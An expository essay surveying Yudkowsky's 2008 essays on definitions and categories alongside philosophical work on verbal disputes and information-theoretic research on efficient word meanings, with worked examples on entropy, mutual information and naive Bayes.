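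People can reasonably draw conclusions that go beyond a definition, as when they expect hemlock to kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Danny's mistake is to offer the dictionary when he has no such evidence about wiggins.

Even a well-supported inference can fail when someone learns more about the case. In *Arguing "By Definition"* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines seeing Socrates in the fields with herbalists, apparently preparing an antidote to hemlock. The relevant probability is now

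P(dies | human, took an antidote)

and no longer P(dies | human). Someone who insists that humans are mortal by definition is going back to the second number and ignoring the antidote. Yudkowsky compares this to insisting that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of showing heads after you have looked at it.

People also use definitions to force something into a category it doesn't resemble. In Yudkowsky's example, someone argues that atheism is by definition a religion because the belief that God does not exist is a belief about God, and so answers a theological question. Nobody needs such an argument for Hinduism, which everyone can see is a religion. Yudkowsky thinks people argue this way about atheism because it is unlike typical religions and they want to attach something to it that the definition leaves out, such as faith without evidence. He considered the phrase "by definition" one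 of the most alarming signs of a bad argument when used outside mathematics, though he based this on thirteen years of noticing the phrase and had kept no statistics.

Sometimes, however, people do need to decide whether something belongs in a category. In 2005 a US federal appeals court treated atheism as a religion for constitutional purposes, in a case about a Wisconsin prisoner who wanted to start a study group for atheists. The court had to decide whether a legal protection for religion also covered people who reject religion, and it could do so without concluding that atheists reason like believers.

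The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander developed Yudkowsky's point about connotations in a 2012 LessWrong post, *The Noncentral Fallacy*, which listed *Sneaking in Connotations* as related reading. His main example is someone who opposes a statue of Martin Luther King on the grounds that King was a criminal. King did break the law, so the statement is true. But when people hear "criminal" they think of a mugger or a bank robber, and they dislike criminals for being greedy and hurting the innocent. King broke laws to protest against injustice, but the speaker relies on listeners to feel about him as they feel about muggers.

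Danny had no reason to think that wiggins were criminals, whereas most people's bad opinion of typical criminals is well founded. Alexander's argument therefore depends on the psychology of typicality, since a category's reputation can be accurate without fitting its unusual members. It also concerns moral attitudes, while Yudkowsky wrote mainly about predictions. Alexander's other examples, "taxation is theft" and "abortion is murder", are harder to judge. A libertarian may believe that theft is wrong because it takes people's property without their consent, and that taxation does the same. An opponent has to answer that reason, and can't do so just by pointing out that tax collectors are not typical thieves.

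### Doing without the word

Yudkowsky's best-known remedy comes from Hasbro's party game Taboo, in which a player has to make a partner guess a word, such as "baseball", without saying it or any of five related words. Yudkowsky describes baseball as "an artificial group conflict" in which people hit a thrown spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and then run between four safe positions. Commenters on *Taboo Your Words* (2008) pointed out that "Babe Ruth" would win faster and that his description also fits rounders, but he wasn't trying to win the game. In his version, a speaker avoids the disputed word and all its synonyms, doesn't invent a replacement, and describes what they expect to observe or how the thing works.

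If Albert and Barry taboo the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and Barry has to say that it causes no auditory experiences. If they then argued over "acoustic vibrations", they could replace it with "pressure waves in a material medium", and if "wave" caused trouble, they could write down the wave equation. They can stop arguing because none of these replacements reveals a disagreement about what happened.

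In Yudkowsky's second case, Albert and Barry appear to agree because both say that Socrates is human. When they taboo "human", they find that Albert meant that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock, and Barry meant that he won't. They had been using one word for two incompatible predictions, and what happens when Socrates drinks hemlock will show which of them is right.

A commenter on this example suggested that Albert might be thinking of the poisonous herb in the carrot family, and Barry of the coniferous tree also called hemlock, which makes a harmless tea. In that case they should have tabooed "hemlock", and they may not disagree after all. The commenter advised writing out the experiment in enough detail for a stranger to perform it, because Albert and Barry would notice the problem when they described the drink. Tabooing a word shows what depends on it, but people still have to guess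 which word to taboo.

The next day, in *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008), Yudkowsky recommended doing this to one's own thoughts. A student who wants to learn may decide that she needs an "education", and then count anything called education as progress. If she describes her days without that word, she may notice that she is sitting beside bored teenagers, hearing things she already knows, to get a piece of paper. He compared her to a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics but rewards test results, and so ends up teaching to the test.

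The exercise can expose a lost purpose, but Yudkowsky's replacement descriptions are not neutral. A degree is a piece of paper that employers accept as evidence of ability, and leaving out the employers makes a student's behaviour look sillier than it is. He points out that every category discards information and that people want it to discard only what is irrelevant, but any description that replaces the category also leaves things out.

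Yudkowsky was also thinking of AI. He told commenters that people could use words such as "moral" and "wise", but that a programmer must break them down into ones and zeroes. "In a sense," he wrote, "the whole art of AGI [artificial general intelligence] is playing rationalist-Taboo" with words for aspects of mind. A reader called PK tried the game on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI with good aims. One answer was that such an AI would steer the universe towards "shared strong attractors" in human aspirations. PK asked for this to be restated without the words "shared", "strong" or "attractor". PK's own version amounted to "obey me", and Yudkowsky asked whether PK would have wanted Archimedes to have such an AI.

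Yudkowsky said that PK was playing correctly, but he would not yet give his own answer because readers lacked the background to follow it. He added that tabooing a word cannot teach someone calculus before algebra. The exchange also shows that people can replace a vague word with a precise one and still have the wrong goal. "Obey me" is clearer than "friendly", but Yudkowsky thought it was a poor plan for the future.

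### Chalmers's test

Philosophers had similar methods. In 1907 William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side, always facing him. James resolved the argument over whether the man goes round the squirrel by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". The man does go round the squirrel if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

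The philosopher David Chalmers turned this kind of answer into a general procedure in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the two sides disagree about what a term in it means and their dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. They need not be able to define the term. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus could agree about the whale's entire anatomy even if neither had an exact definition of "fish".

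Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed term, then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. This remaining disagreement must be part of the original one and must not itself be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the term. For example, two people arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will soon find that they disagree over whether he cut his ex-wife's neck with a knife. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was verbal, apart from one kind of exception.

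When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests using a numbered version of the word for each meaning. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, much as Albert and Barry used "alberzle" and "bargulum". They may still disagree about which kind moral responsibility requires. If they agree on that and on everything else about the two kinds, they were arguing only about the word "freedom".

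Chalmers's method of elimination closely resembles Yudkowsky's technique, but Chalmers did not get the idea from him. He had already applied the method to debates about physicalism in a 2005 talk, three years before *Taboo Your Words*. Yudkowsky called tabooing a "nonstandard" tool, but one reader replied that they had always done this when a conversation got stuck on a word, and LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares it to what philosophers call unpacking a term. Yudkowsky's main contribution was to make the technique memorable and turn it into a habit for many readers.

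Chalmers was more careful about disagreements that people can't restate in other words. Suppose two philosophers disagree over whether duties or consequences determine which acts are right. If they taboo "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If they also taboo "ought" and every other moral term, they may agree on every remaining fact about an act and be unable to state their disagreement. Chalmers denies that this makes their dispute verbal. They have reached what he calls a bedrock concept, which is so basic that people can't use simpler terms to clarify a disagreement about it.

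Chalmers's other main example is whether mice are conscious. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it has experiences. But if they agreed on every other fact about a vehicle, it would be hard to believe that they still really disagreed about whether it was a car. He thinks bedrock concepts are rare, and suggests that "ought", "conscious" and perhaps "exists" express them.

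This is a serious limit on tabooing. When someone cannot replace a term, the term may be confused or it may be basic, and the test does not show which. Yudkowsky predicted that most believers asked to say what they believe without the word "God" would be unable to answer, because their belief is mostly a profession of faith. He may be right about many of them, but someone who cannot explain red to a blind person has not shown that "red" is an empty word. People disagree about whether consciousness is a basic concept or a confused one. Chalmers treats it as bedrock, whereas Daniel Dennett held that once we know what a brain does, no real question about consciousness remains. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against those who reject the idea of bedrock altogether.

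### When the word is worth fighting over

Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal implies that the two sides should stop. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave reasons to think the two sides should often continue. They argued that people who use a word in different senses may be disagreeing about how everyone ought to use it. They called this a metalinguistic negotiation.

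Their clearest example is torture. Two people agree on what happens when an interrogator waterboards a prisoner. One follows the United Nations and uses "torture" for the infliction of severe suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and reserves the word for pain as severe as that accompanying organ failure or death. The first says waterboarding is torture and the second says it isn't. Both statements could be true, given what each person means by the word, but the two still disagree because each wants the other, and the public, to use the word in a particular way.

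Yudkowsky's remedies work poorly here. Albert and Barry would have settled the meaning of "sound" by a coin flip, but neither of these two would accept that. Giving each of them a new word would not help either, because whoever gave up "torture" would also give up the word's legal and moral force. Treaties and criminal laws forbid "torture", and people feel a horror of it that they would not feel towards "torture₂".

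Chalmers accepts much of this. He says that what a community counts as torture can seriously affect its attitudes, and he borrows Charles Sanders Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words should mean. He regards the dispute over Pluto as verbal but thinks astronomers could sensibly ask which use of "planet" would best suit the word's scientific and cultural roles. He also cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who argued that people should choose meanings for "race" and "gender" partly by the practical purposes those words serve.

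Yudkowsky came close to the same view in *The Argument from Common Usage*. He wrote that the fight to have both black and white people counted as "people" was the wrong time to coin two words, because the whole point was to deny a moral distinction. But elsewhere in the essay he treated mutual understanding as the only benefit of shared usage. The example of "people" shows another benefit, since a group that shares a word can also share the rights and duties attached to it.

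He could reply that the people arguing about torture should still taboo the word. They might then ask whether the law should punish interrogators who waterboard, or whether such interrogators deserve the same condemnation as someone who pulls out fingernails. These are real moral disagreements, and stating them is useful, but they don't always replace the argument over the word. Two people might agree that waterboarding should be illegal and still disagree over whether to call it torture, because one of them fears that a broader use would weaken the word. Judges applying an existing ban must also decide what "torture" covers, even when everyone has described the alternatives clearly.

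Critics of Plunkett and Sundell object that most people who say "waterboarding is torture" would insist they are talking about waterboarding, not a word. Plunkett and Sundell replied in 2021 that speakers can be mistaken about what they are doing in a conversation. This is plausible, since Albert and Barry also thought they were talking about a tree. But it makes the theory harder to test, because asking the speakers will not settle whether they are negotiating.

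Experiments published in 2013 by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman suggest another reason why people who agree on the facts keep arguing. The researchers described someone who does the daily work of a scientist but has no commitment to finding the truth. People tended to accept that this person was a scientist in one sense but ultimately not a true scientist. They were less willing to make this distinction for the study's control words. Many people seem to have two standards for "scientist", one about what a person does and one about the values the work should express. Someone who knows what a researcher does every day and still asks "But is she really a scientist?" may be asking whether she lives up to those values. Yudkowsky's picture of a leftover node in the mind would not account for this.

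Yudkowsky's claim that people are done once they understand each other therefore holds for "sound" but not for "torture" or "people". He did say that new words would end only "a substantial fraction" of disputes over categories, though he had no figures for how large. His criticisms of how people argue hold up better. Someone who wants a wider definition of torture cannot support it by pointing to a dictionary, since the proposal is to change or defend what the dictionary records. Winning the argument also doesn't change how much waterboarding hurts. The two sides have to compare the consequences of using the word each way, and to do that they first need to describe the practice without it.

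## Definitions as compression: when a word earns its place

People who taboo a word can usually manage without it, but they have to say more. In *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, Yudkowsky asks why anyone would want the word "human" when "mortal featherless biped" would do. He answers that short words save effort when they stand for things people often need to mention. He uses information theory to work out which combinations of properties should have their own word.

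### Entropy and short codes

In *Entropy, and Short Codes* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with an object that could be in any of eight equally likely states. You can find out which with three yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. The object's entropy is the average number of questions you need if you choose them well, which here is 3 bits.

You need fewer questions on average when some states are more likely than others. Yudkowsky's second object, Y, has four states, and the first is as likely as the other three combined. Numbering them 00, 01, 10 and 11 would take two digits every time, so he gives the more likely states shorter codes.

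| State | Probability | Code | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y2 | 1/4 | 01 | 2 |
| Y3 | 1/8 | 001 | 3 |
| Y4 | 1/8 | 000 | 3 |

The average length is:

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 digits

No code for Y can do better on average. The general formula for the entropy of a system S, added up over all its states, is:

H(S) = −Σ P(Sᵢ) log₂ P(Sᵢ)

The ideal code for a state with probability P has −log₂ P digits, so each time you halve the probability you add one digit.

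Y4 needs a three-digit code even though the two-digit code 10 is unused. If Y4 were 10, the message 1001 could mean Y4 followed by Y2, or Y1 followed by Y3. Because 1 stands for Y1, no other code can begin with 1, which rules out half of all possible strings. The code 01 takes up another quarter, and 001 and 000 take up an eighth each, which leaves none. Shortening one code therefore means lengthening another. Yudkowsky concludes that "short words are a conserved resource" and that people should use them for what they say most often.

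He sees the same pattern in English, where "chair" has one syllable and "recliner" and "furniture" have three each. People mostly talk about chairs, because nearly all chairs have the same use, whereas furniture includes beds and tables. Human languages are less strict than his code, though, because listeners can use context to tell meanings apart. Thomas Brochhagen and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 languages, according to the University of Namur's *2000 languages use the same patterns*. *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a press release from Brochhagen's university, UPF in Barcelona, reports that languages tend to reuse a word for a second concept when this causes no confusion, and to gain a new word when it would. English speakers, for example, use "wing" for part of a bird and part of a plane.

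### Mutual information

Knowing one property of an object often tells you something about its other properties. Suppose X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8, and Y any number from 1 to 4, so their entropies are 3 bits and 2 bits. If they were independent, identifying both would take five yes-or-no questions. But if you know that X and Y are either both odd or both even, you need only four. Once you learn in three questions that X is 5, Y must be 1 or 3, and one more question settles which.

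The missing question is the mutual information of X and Y, the number of bits by which learning one reduces, on average, your uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit

Yudkowsky then gives an example with unequal probabilities, using the four-state Y from the code above and a two-state variable Z.

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 12/64 | 8/64 | 1/64 | 3/64 | 24/64 |
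| Z2 | 20/64 | 8/64 | 7/64 | 5/64 | 40/64 |
| Total | 32/64 | 16/64 | 8/64 | 8/64 | 1 |

If Y and Z were unrelated, you could get every entry by multiplying its row total by its column total. That works for Y1 and Y4 but not for Y2 and Y3. Z1 and Y2, for example, would occur together 6 times in 64, and in fact do so 8 times. Yudkowsky was confident that the entropy of the pair would be lower than the two separate entropies added together, but wrote that he had not checked. He was right, though the difference is small:

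I(Y;Z) = 1.750 + 0.954 − 2.664 = 0.040 bits

This is an average, and some values of Y are more informative about Z than others. Observing Y2 raises the probability of Z1 from 37.5 per cent to 50 per cent, and observing Y3 lowers it to 12.5 per cent. But observing Y1, which occurs half the time, doesn't change the probabilities for Z at all.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, which can seem odd to someone trained in logic, because all ravens are black but not all black things are ravens. Suppose that 1 per cent of the birds in a region are ravens and 10 per cent are black. Learning that a bird is a raven makes it ten times as likely to be black, raising the probability from 10 to 100 per cent. Learning that a bird is black also makes it ten times as likely to be a raven, raising the probability from 1 to 10 per cent.

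### When "wiggin" is worth having

The same ratio shows when a word for a combination of properties saves space. Let G stand for green eyes and B for black hair. In an efficient code, mentioning the two separately takes −log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(B) digits, and a single word for people with both takes −log₂ P(G and B). The difference is:

saving = log₂ [ P(G and B) / (P(G) × P(B)) ]

The word "wiggin", meaning a person with green eyes and black hair, shortens messages only if the two traits occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that 10 per cent of people have green eyes and 20 per cent have black hair. If the traits are unrelated, 2 per cent of people have both. Saying "green-eyed" and "black-haired" separately then takes 3.32 + 2.32 = 5.64 binary digits, and "wiggin" also takes 5.64, so the new word saves nothing. If 4 per cent of people have both, "wiggin" takes 4.64 digits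 and saves one digit every time someone uses it.

A word can also be useful because it predicts something else. Suppose eye colour and hair colour are unrelated, but half of all wiggins love ketchup, compared with a quarter of people in general. You still have to check a man's eyes and hair separately, but you can then make a better guess about whether he loves ketchup. If neither condition holds, Yudkowsky says the word "is a lie", or at least an error. He compares defining a word to making a promise, since listeners assume that a speaker who introduces a new word has some use for it. Danny, who expected the man in the restaurant to be a criminal, had no evidence that the word "wiggin" was useful in either way.

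Yudkowsky's claim that "wiggin" is useful "precisely when" it meets one of these conditions is too strong. Far too many combinations of properties occur slightly more often than chance for anyone to learn a word for each. Shortening a message by one digit also helps little if people hardly ever mention the combination. In the next essay, Yudkowsky also requires the boundary to be simple.

A reader objected that a language built this way would have no words for rare but important things, such as geniuses and albinos. Another replied that such a language would name the most common clusters first and give longer names to the rest. A better answer is that a rare combination of features can still be much more common than chance would predict. Few people have white hair, very pale skin and poor eyesight from birth, but these features occur together far more often than they would if they were independent,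 so the rule supports having the word "albino".

A harder problem is that the most compact codes don't look like languages. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, note that an optimal code of the kind Yudkowsky describes can give every complete message its own form. It might use "vek" for "a cat with a dog", with no part that means "cat". They propose that languages also make it easy to predict the next sound from the sounds just before it. In one simulation, the messages were the results of three weighted coin flips. The best codes used a separate letter for each coin when the coins were independent, but expressed two coins' results as one unit when those two were linked strongly enough.

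This agrees with Yudkowsky's rule for strong correlations, and explains why a slight correlation between eye and hair colour might not justify a word. Futrell and Hahn also looked at ratings of English words for features such as whether they involve the head or the arms. These features correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with whether a noun was singular or plural. As their theory predicts, English speakers express the features of a cat together in "cat" and mark the number separately with "-s".

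### Short descriptions and good guesses

Yudkowsky treats compression and inference as two sides of the same thing. Fass and Feldman, in *Categorization Under Complexity*, derive the connection from Bayes's rule. A learner who has seen some data D should prefer the hypothesis H with the highest probability given D, and that is the hypothesis that makes this sum smallest:

−log P(D | H) − log P(H)

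If −log P is the length of a description, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

Fass and Feldman tested whether people find categories with short descriptions easier to learn. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to tell allied spaceships from enemy ones by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. The researchers divided the possible shapes into a four-by-four grid and made four of the sixteen squares one category. They used twelve such patterns, with shortest descriptions of about 8 to 28 bits. People did worse on patterns with longer descriptions, and description length accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in their scores.

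The result depends on how the researchers described the patterns. They used combinations of rectangles, so a solid block of squares has a short description and a scattered pattern has a long one. Different basic shapes would change some of these lengths. Yudkowsky's rule has the same limitation, because it depends on which properties people choose to count.

### Categories and conditional independence

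The word "human" lets people predict many things at once. In *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* (2008), Yudkowsky considers five: whether something speaks a language, has two arms and ten digits, wears clothes, has red blood, and would die from drinking hemlock. If you don't yet know whether an object is a human or something else, such as an apple or a rock, each property is evidence for all the others.

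A category can simplify predictions that could otherwise be very complicated. Once you know that someone is human, learning that she never wears clothes may tell you nothing more about whether she can speak. Speech and clothes are then conditionally independent given that she is human. In the example of odd and even numbers, once you know that X and Y are both even, learning that Y is 4 tells you nothing more about X. Alignment researchers later built a theory of natural abstractions around a similar condition.

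Naive Bayes, like the network with a central node for "blegg", assumes that the features are all independent of each other once the category is known. MIT's *Bayes notes*, written for a course, explain that the method is called "naive" because this assumption is "often unjustified".

Suppose that bleggs and rubes are equally common at Susan's factory, and that these invented figures describe them:

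| | Bleggs | Rubes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Furry | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Contains vanadium | 98% | 2% | 49 to 1 |

You see a blue, furry object. The odds start even, and naive Bayes multiplies them by the ratio for each feature you have observed:

1 × 19 × 9 = 171 to 1

The probability that the object is a blegg is therefore 171/172, or about 99.4 per cent. To find the probability of vanadium, you allow for both possibilities:

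(171/172 × 0.98) + (1/172 × 0.02) = 0.974

So there is about a 97.4 per cent chance that the object contains vanadium.

A network with a central node can do this calculation. The link from colour has a weight of log₂ 19, about 4.2, and the link from texture has a weight of log₂ 9, about 3.2. The central node adds them to get 7.4, and an S-shaped function turns the total into a probability of 99.4 per cent. Yudkowsky guesses that this is one reason such functions often work well in neural networks.

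The method becomes overconfident when features are correlated within a category. Suppose that all the blue rubes happen to be furry. The percentages in the table stay the same, but 5 per cent of rubes are now both blue and furry, not the 0.5 per cent calculated by naive Bayes. If colour and fur are independent among bleggs, 85.5 per cent of bleggs have both. The correct odds are 85.5 to 5, or 17.1 to 1, and the probability of vanadium falls to about 92.7 per cent. You would still put most blue, furry objects in the right bin, but you would make almost ten times as many mistakes as you expected.

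Repeated evidence makes this worse. If you add a second camera that always agrees with the first and treat it as a separate feature, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 19 again, although you have learned nothing new. Yudkowsky makes a similar mistake on purpose when he adds a third variable to the odd-even example, recording whether the numbers are odd or even. Subtracting one bit for each pair of variables gives a total entropy of 3 bits, but the correct answer is 4, because all three pairs share the same bit of information.

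Yudkowsky accepts that the assumption is rarely quite true. In his own example of humans, babies can't talk, walk or read, so these abilities go together even among humans. A narrower category, here "baby", reduces the problem, as with small birds and singing.

### Colour words in 110 languages

Yudkowsky illustrated his claims about short codes with a few English words. Ten years later, Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby tested whether whole sets of colour words are efficient. They used the information bottleneck, a method from a 1999 paper by Tishby and two colleagues, and did not draw on Yudkowsky's essays.

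In their model, a speaker thinks of a colour and says a word, and a listener tries to work out which colour it was. Two quantities matter. The complexity of the vocabulary, I(M;W), is the mutual information between the speaker's meaning and the word. Its accuracy, I(W;U), is the mutual information between the word and the actual colour. The best vocabulary makes this as small as possible:

I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

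The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets. A language with a single word for all colours has a complexity of zero, but that word doesn't help the listener tell which colour is meant. If people needed to mention 330 colours equally often and had a different word for each, the complexity would be about 8.4 bits. Real languages fall between these extremes.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues used data from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and from a similar study of American English. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) reports that all the languages were close to the best possible trade-off, and that small changes in β explained much of the difference between languages. A workshop paper from the same project, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck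 principle* (2018), gives an average deviation from the optimum of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier measure of complexity that counted the common colour words.

The researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, which could have made the languages look more efficient than they are. To guard against this, they made this estimate from four fifths of the languages and tested the model on the rest.

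The colour studies suggest that even very basic words such as "red" compress sensations. A language with five colour words divides hundreds of distinguishable shades into five groups, in a way that helps a listener guess the shade. Yudkowsky had suggested that such words might be an exception to his rule, because people use them to report raw sensations without compressing them.

The studies don't directly test Yudkowsky's claim about short words, because they measure complexity in bits, not syllables. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, point out that if each meaning always has one word, complexity depends only on how often people use each word. A scattered set of shades is therefore no more complex than a compact patch of colour that people mention equally often. The scattered set does worse only because its name gives the listener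 a poorer idea of which shade the speaker meant. The evidence therefore gives more support to Yudkowsky's view that good categories help people make inferences than to his view about word length.

### How much efficiency explains

Researchers have since found similar efficiency in other parts of language. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the work to names for containers and animals. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists later results for personal pronouns and for grammatical markers of number, tense and evidence. Steinert-Threlkeld, a colleague and Nathaniel Imel also studied words such as "may" and "must", using data from 27 languages. They measured a word's complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for its meaning. English "may", which can express possibility or permission, needs three terms,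 while "mought", an invented word that would express possibility or duty, needs four. Real languages came closer to the best trade-off than artificial ones did, and the best possible languages had no words like "mought".

Efficiency alone does not explain human categories. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten colour words each. They chose a central colour for each word at random and made the word more likely to be used for shades close to that colour. All the vocabularies were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the real ones, but 38 per cent were unlike any language in the survey. It seems that almost any vocabulary whose words cover compact patches of colour will do well on this measure.

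Carlsson and colleagues got closer to human vocabularies by simulating how languages change. Pairs of small neural networks learned colour words from the previous generation, played a game in which one named a colour and the other had to identify it, and passed the resulting words on. After up to 250 generations, their vocabularies were efficient and resembled human ones more than the random vocabularies did. Neither learning alone nor the game alone produced this result as clearly.

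Experiments with people suggest the same. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, describe a 2013 study in which people learned a random set of colour categories and taught it to others, in 20 chains of 13 generations. The categories gradually came to resemble those of real languages, and a later analysis found they had also become highly efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky saw a similar change when they replaced the people with large language models, though three of the four models ended up with simpler vocabularies than many human languages.

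Researchers still disagree about which property of a good category matters most. One candidate is convexity, which means that if two shades are both "blue", so is every shade between them. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) showed that a vocabulary can be convex without being efficient, and vice versa. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that Imel and Zaslavsky also found efficiency to be the better guide to which colour vocabularies exist. They think most explanations in this field show how languages could have come to be as they are, but do not establish how they actually did.

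### Tigers and other urgent messages

A commenter on *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* argued that even an ideal language would not make the average message as short as possible, because some rare messages are urgent. A warning about a tiger should be short even if people seldom need it.

This is a good objection to setting word length by frequency alone, but a small change to the mathematics can answer it. Suppose that in the four-state code Y4 means a tiger, and that each extra digit does eight times as much harm in a tiger warning as in any other message. The revised method multiplies each message's probability by the harm each extra digit does, and gives the shortest code to the message with the largest result. Y4 then gets the code 1, and Y1, Y2 and Y3 get 01, 001 and 000. The average message grows from 1.75 to 2.25 digits, but the warning shrinks from three digits to one,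 and the total harm from delay falls by about 29 per cent.

Urgency matters less for deciding which categories to have. Tigers have stripes, large teeth and a tendency to attack, and these go together far more often than chance, so "tiger" passes Yudkowsky's test regardless of urgency. A harder case is a hospital that wants a single alarm word for patients who are allergic to penicillin and have just received some. The allergy and the injection may occur together no more often than chance, but the combination predicts that the patient may soon stop breathing, and the test also allows a word that predicts something further. The test doesn't consider how much anybody cares about the prediction, so a love of ketchup and a fatal reaction count equally if they are equally probable.

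The later research includes part of what the commenter wanted. The colour models give more weight to the colours that people most need to mention, a factor researchers call communicative need. But they usually estimate need from how people name things or how often words appear in text, so a rare emergency would still get a low weight. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* separates a word's usefulness for a particular task from how well it conveys the speaker's meaning in general, which is closer to the distinction needed in the tiger example. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that the studies they review assume the same needs in every language, so those studies cannot show whether people who live near tigers talk about them differently from people who don't.

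## August 2008: categories that depend on values, and teaching them to a machine

Yudkowsky's rules about compression determine which categories deserve a word, but a learner also has to find those categories among all the possible ones. He counts the possibilities in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008). He uses "concept" as machine learning researchers do, to mean a rule that sorts examples into members and non-members. For example, someone who hears that 2, 14 and 8 are members and that 3, 23 and 9 are not will probably guess that the rule is "even numbers". Conceptspace is the set of all such rules, and it is far larger than thingspace.

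### Counting concepts

Yudkowsky adapts an example from a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in which a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. The program has four facts about each day: whether the sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, whether the air is warm or cold, whether the humidity is normal or high, and whether the wind is strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible kinds of day.

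A simple way to write a concept is to give each attribute either a required value or a question mark, which matches any value. The rule {Sunny, ?, ?, Weak} matches every sunny day with a weak wind. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 rules of this kind, plus one that matches no days, for a total of 109.

Suppose the program learns that two sunny, warm, humid days were good for tennis, one with strong wind and one with weak wind, and that a rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind was bad. Only six of the 109 rules fit these examples. The narrowest accepts only sunny, warm, humid days, and the two broadest accept all sunny days or all warm days. The six rules classify many days differently, but they all reject any cold day that isn't sunny, so the program can already rule out seven days it has never seen.

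This notation can't express some reasonable rules, such as "sunny or warm", which also fits the data. But a program that considered every possible concept, and treated them all as equally likely, couldn't generalize from its examples. Any set of days is a concept, so 24 days form 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 concepts. The three examples eliminate seven eighths of them and leave 2,097,152. For any day the program hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining concepts include it. The rainy, cold, humid day with a strong wind therefore gives the program no information about the same day with a weak wind. Even after the program had seen 23 of the days, two concepts would remain, one that includes the last day and one that doesn't.

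A learner can therefore generalise only if it has an inductive bias, a preference for some concepts over others that fit the same data. The bias may exclude some concepts entirely, as in the 109-rule notation, or just give some a higher starting probability. Either way, the learner needs the bias before it can infer anything about new cases from the data.

The gap widens quickly as attributes are added. With forty yes-or-no attributes, there are 2⁴⁰ possible objects, over a trillion, and 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ concepts. The restricted notation allows about 12 quintillion rules. If each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, 64 examples are enough to find the right one. An unrestricted learner would need to see every object. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because a learner rules out far more concepts in advance than it does with evidence.

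### Simple boundaries

Yudkowsky had advised people to draw category boundaries around unusually dense regions of thingspace. He now adds that the boundaries must be simple. Otherwise someone could define "human" by listing the exact shape of every person who has ever died of hemlock. The list would fit past experience perfectly but would not cover Socrates, whose shape differs slightly from all of theirs. He says this is why words need intensions as well as extensions. He admits that his advice is somewhat circular, since people have to sort things a little before they can measure density.

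Simplicity also depends on the language. "Sunny or warm" is three words in English but can't be written in the tennis notation. Requiring simplicity is therefore another inductive bias, and the essay doesn't say which language a learner should use.

Yudkowsky also argues that, with so many concepts available, anyone who singles one out needs a reason. He compares someone who introduces "wiggin" without one to a detective who, with no evidence, names a random stranger as a murder suspect. Commenters suggested a reason he had neglected, which is that people want things. One imagined a vanadium collector who could carry only small rocks and would therefore find it useful to have a word, "sparg", for small rocks containing vanadium, even if size and vanadium were unrelated. The reply was that anyone watching the collector come home would find spargs in his load far more often than by chance.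 This reply preserves Yudkowsky's rule, but only by counting the collector's wants among the facts that the word helps to predict.

### Poison, persons and paperclips

Yudkowsky returned to the subject of wants on 24 August 2008, in two essays about categories and AI. The first, on what he called unnatural categories, is labelled as a sequel to *Disguised Queries* and the essay on conceptspace, both from the series on words.

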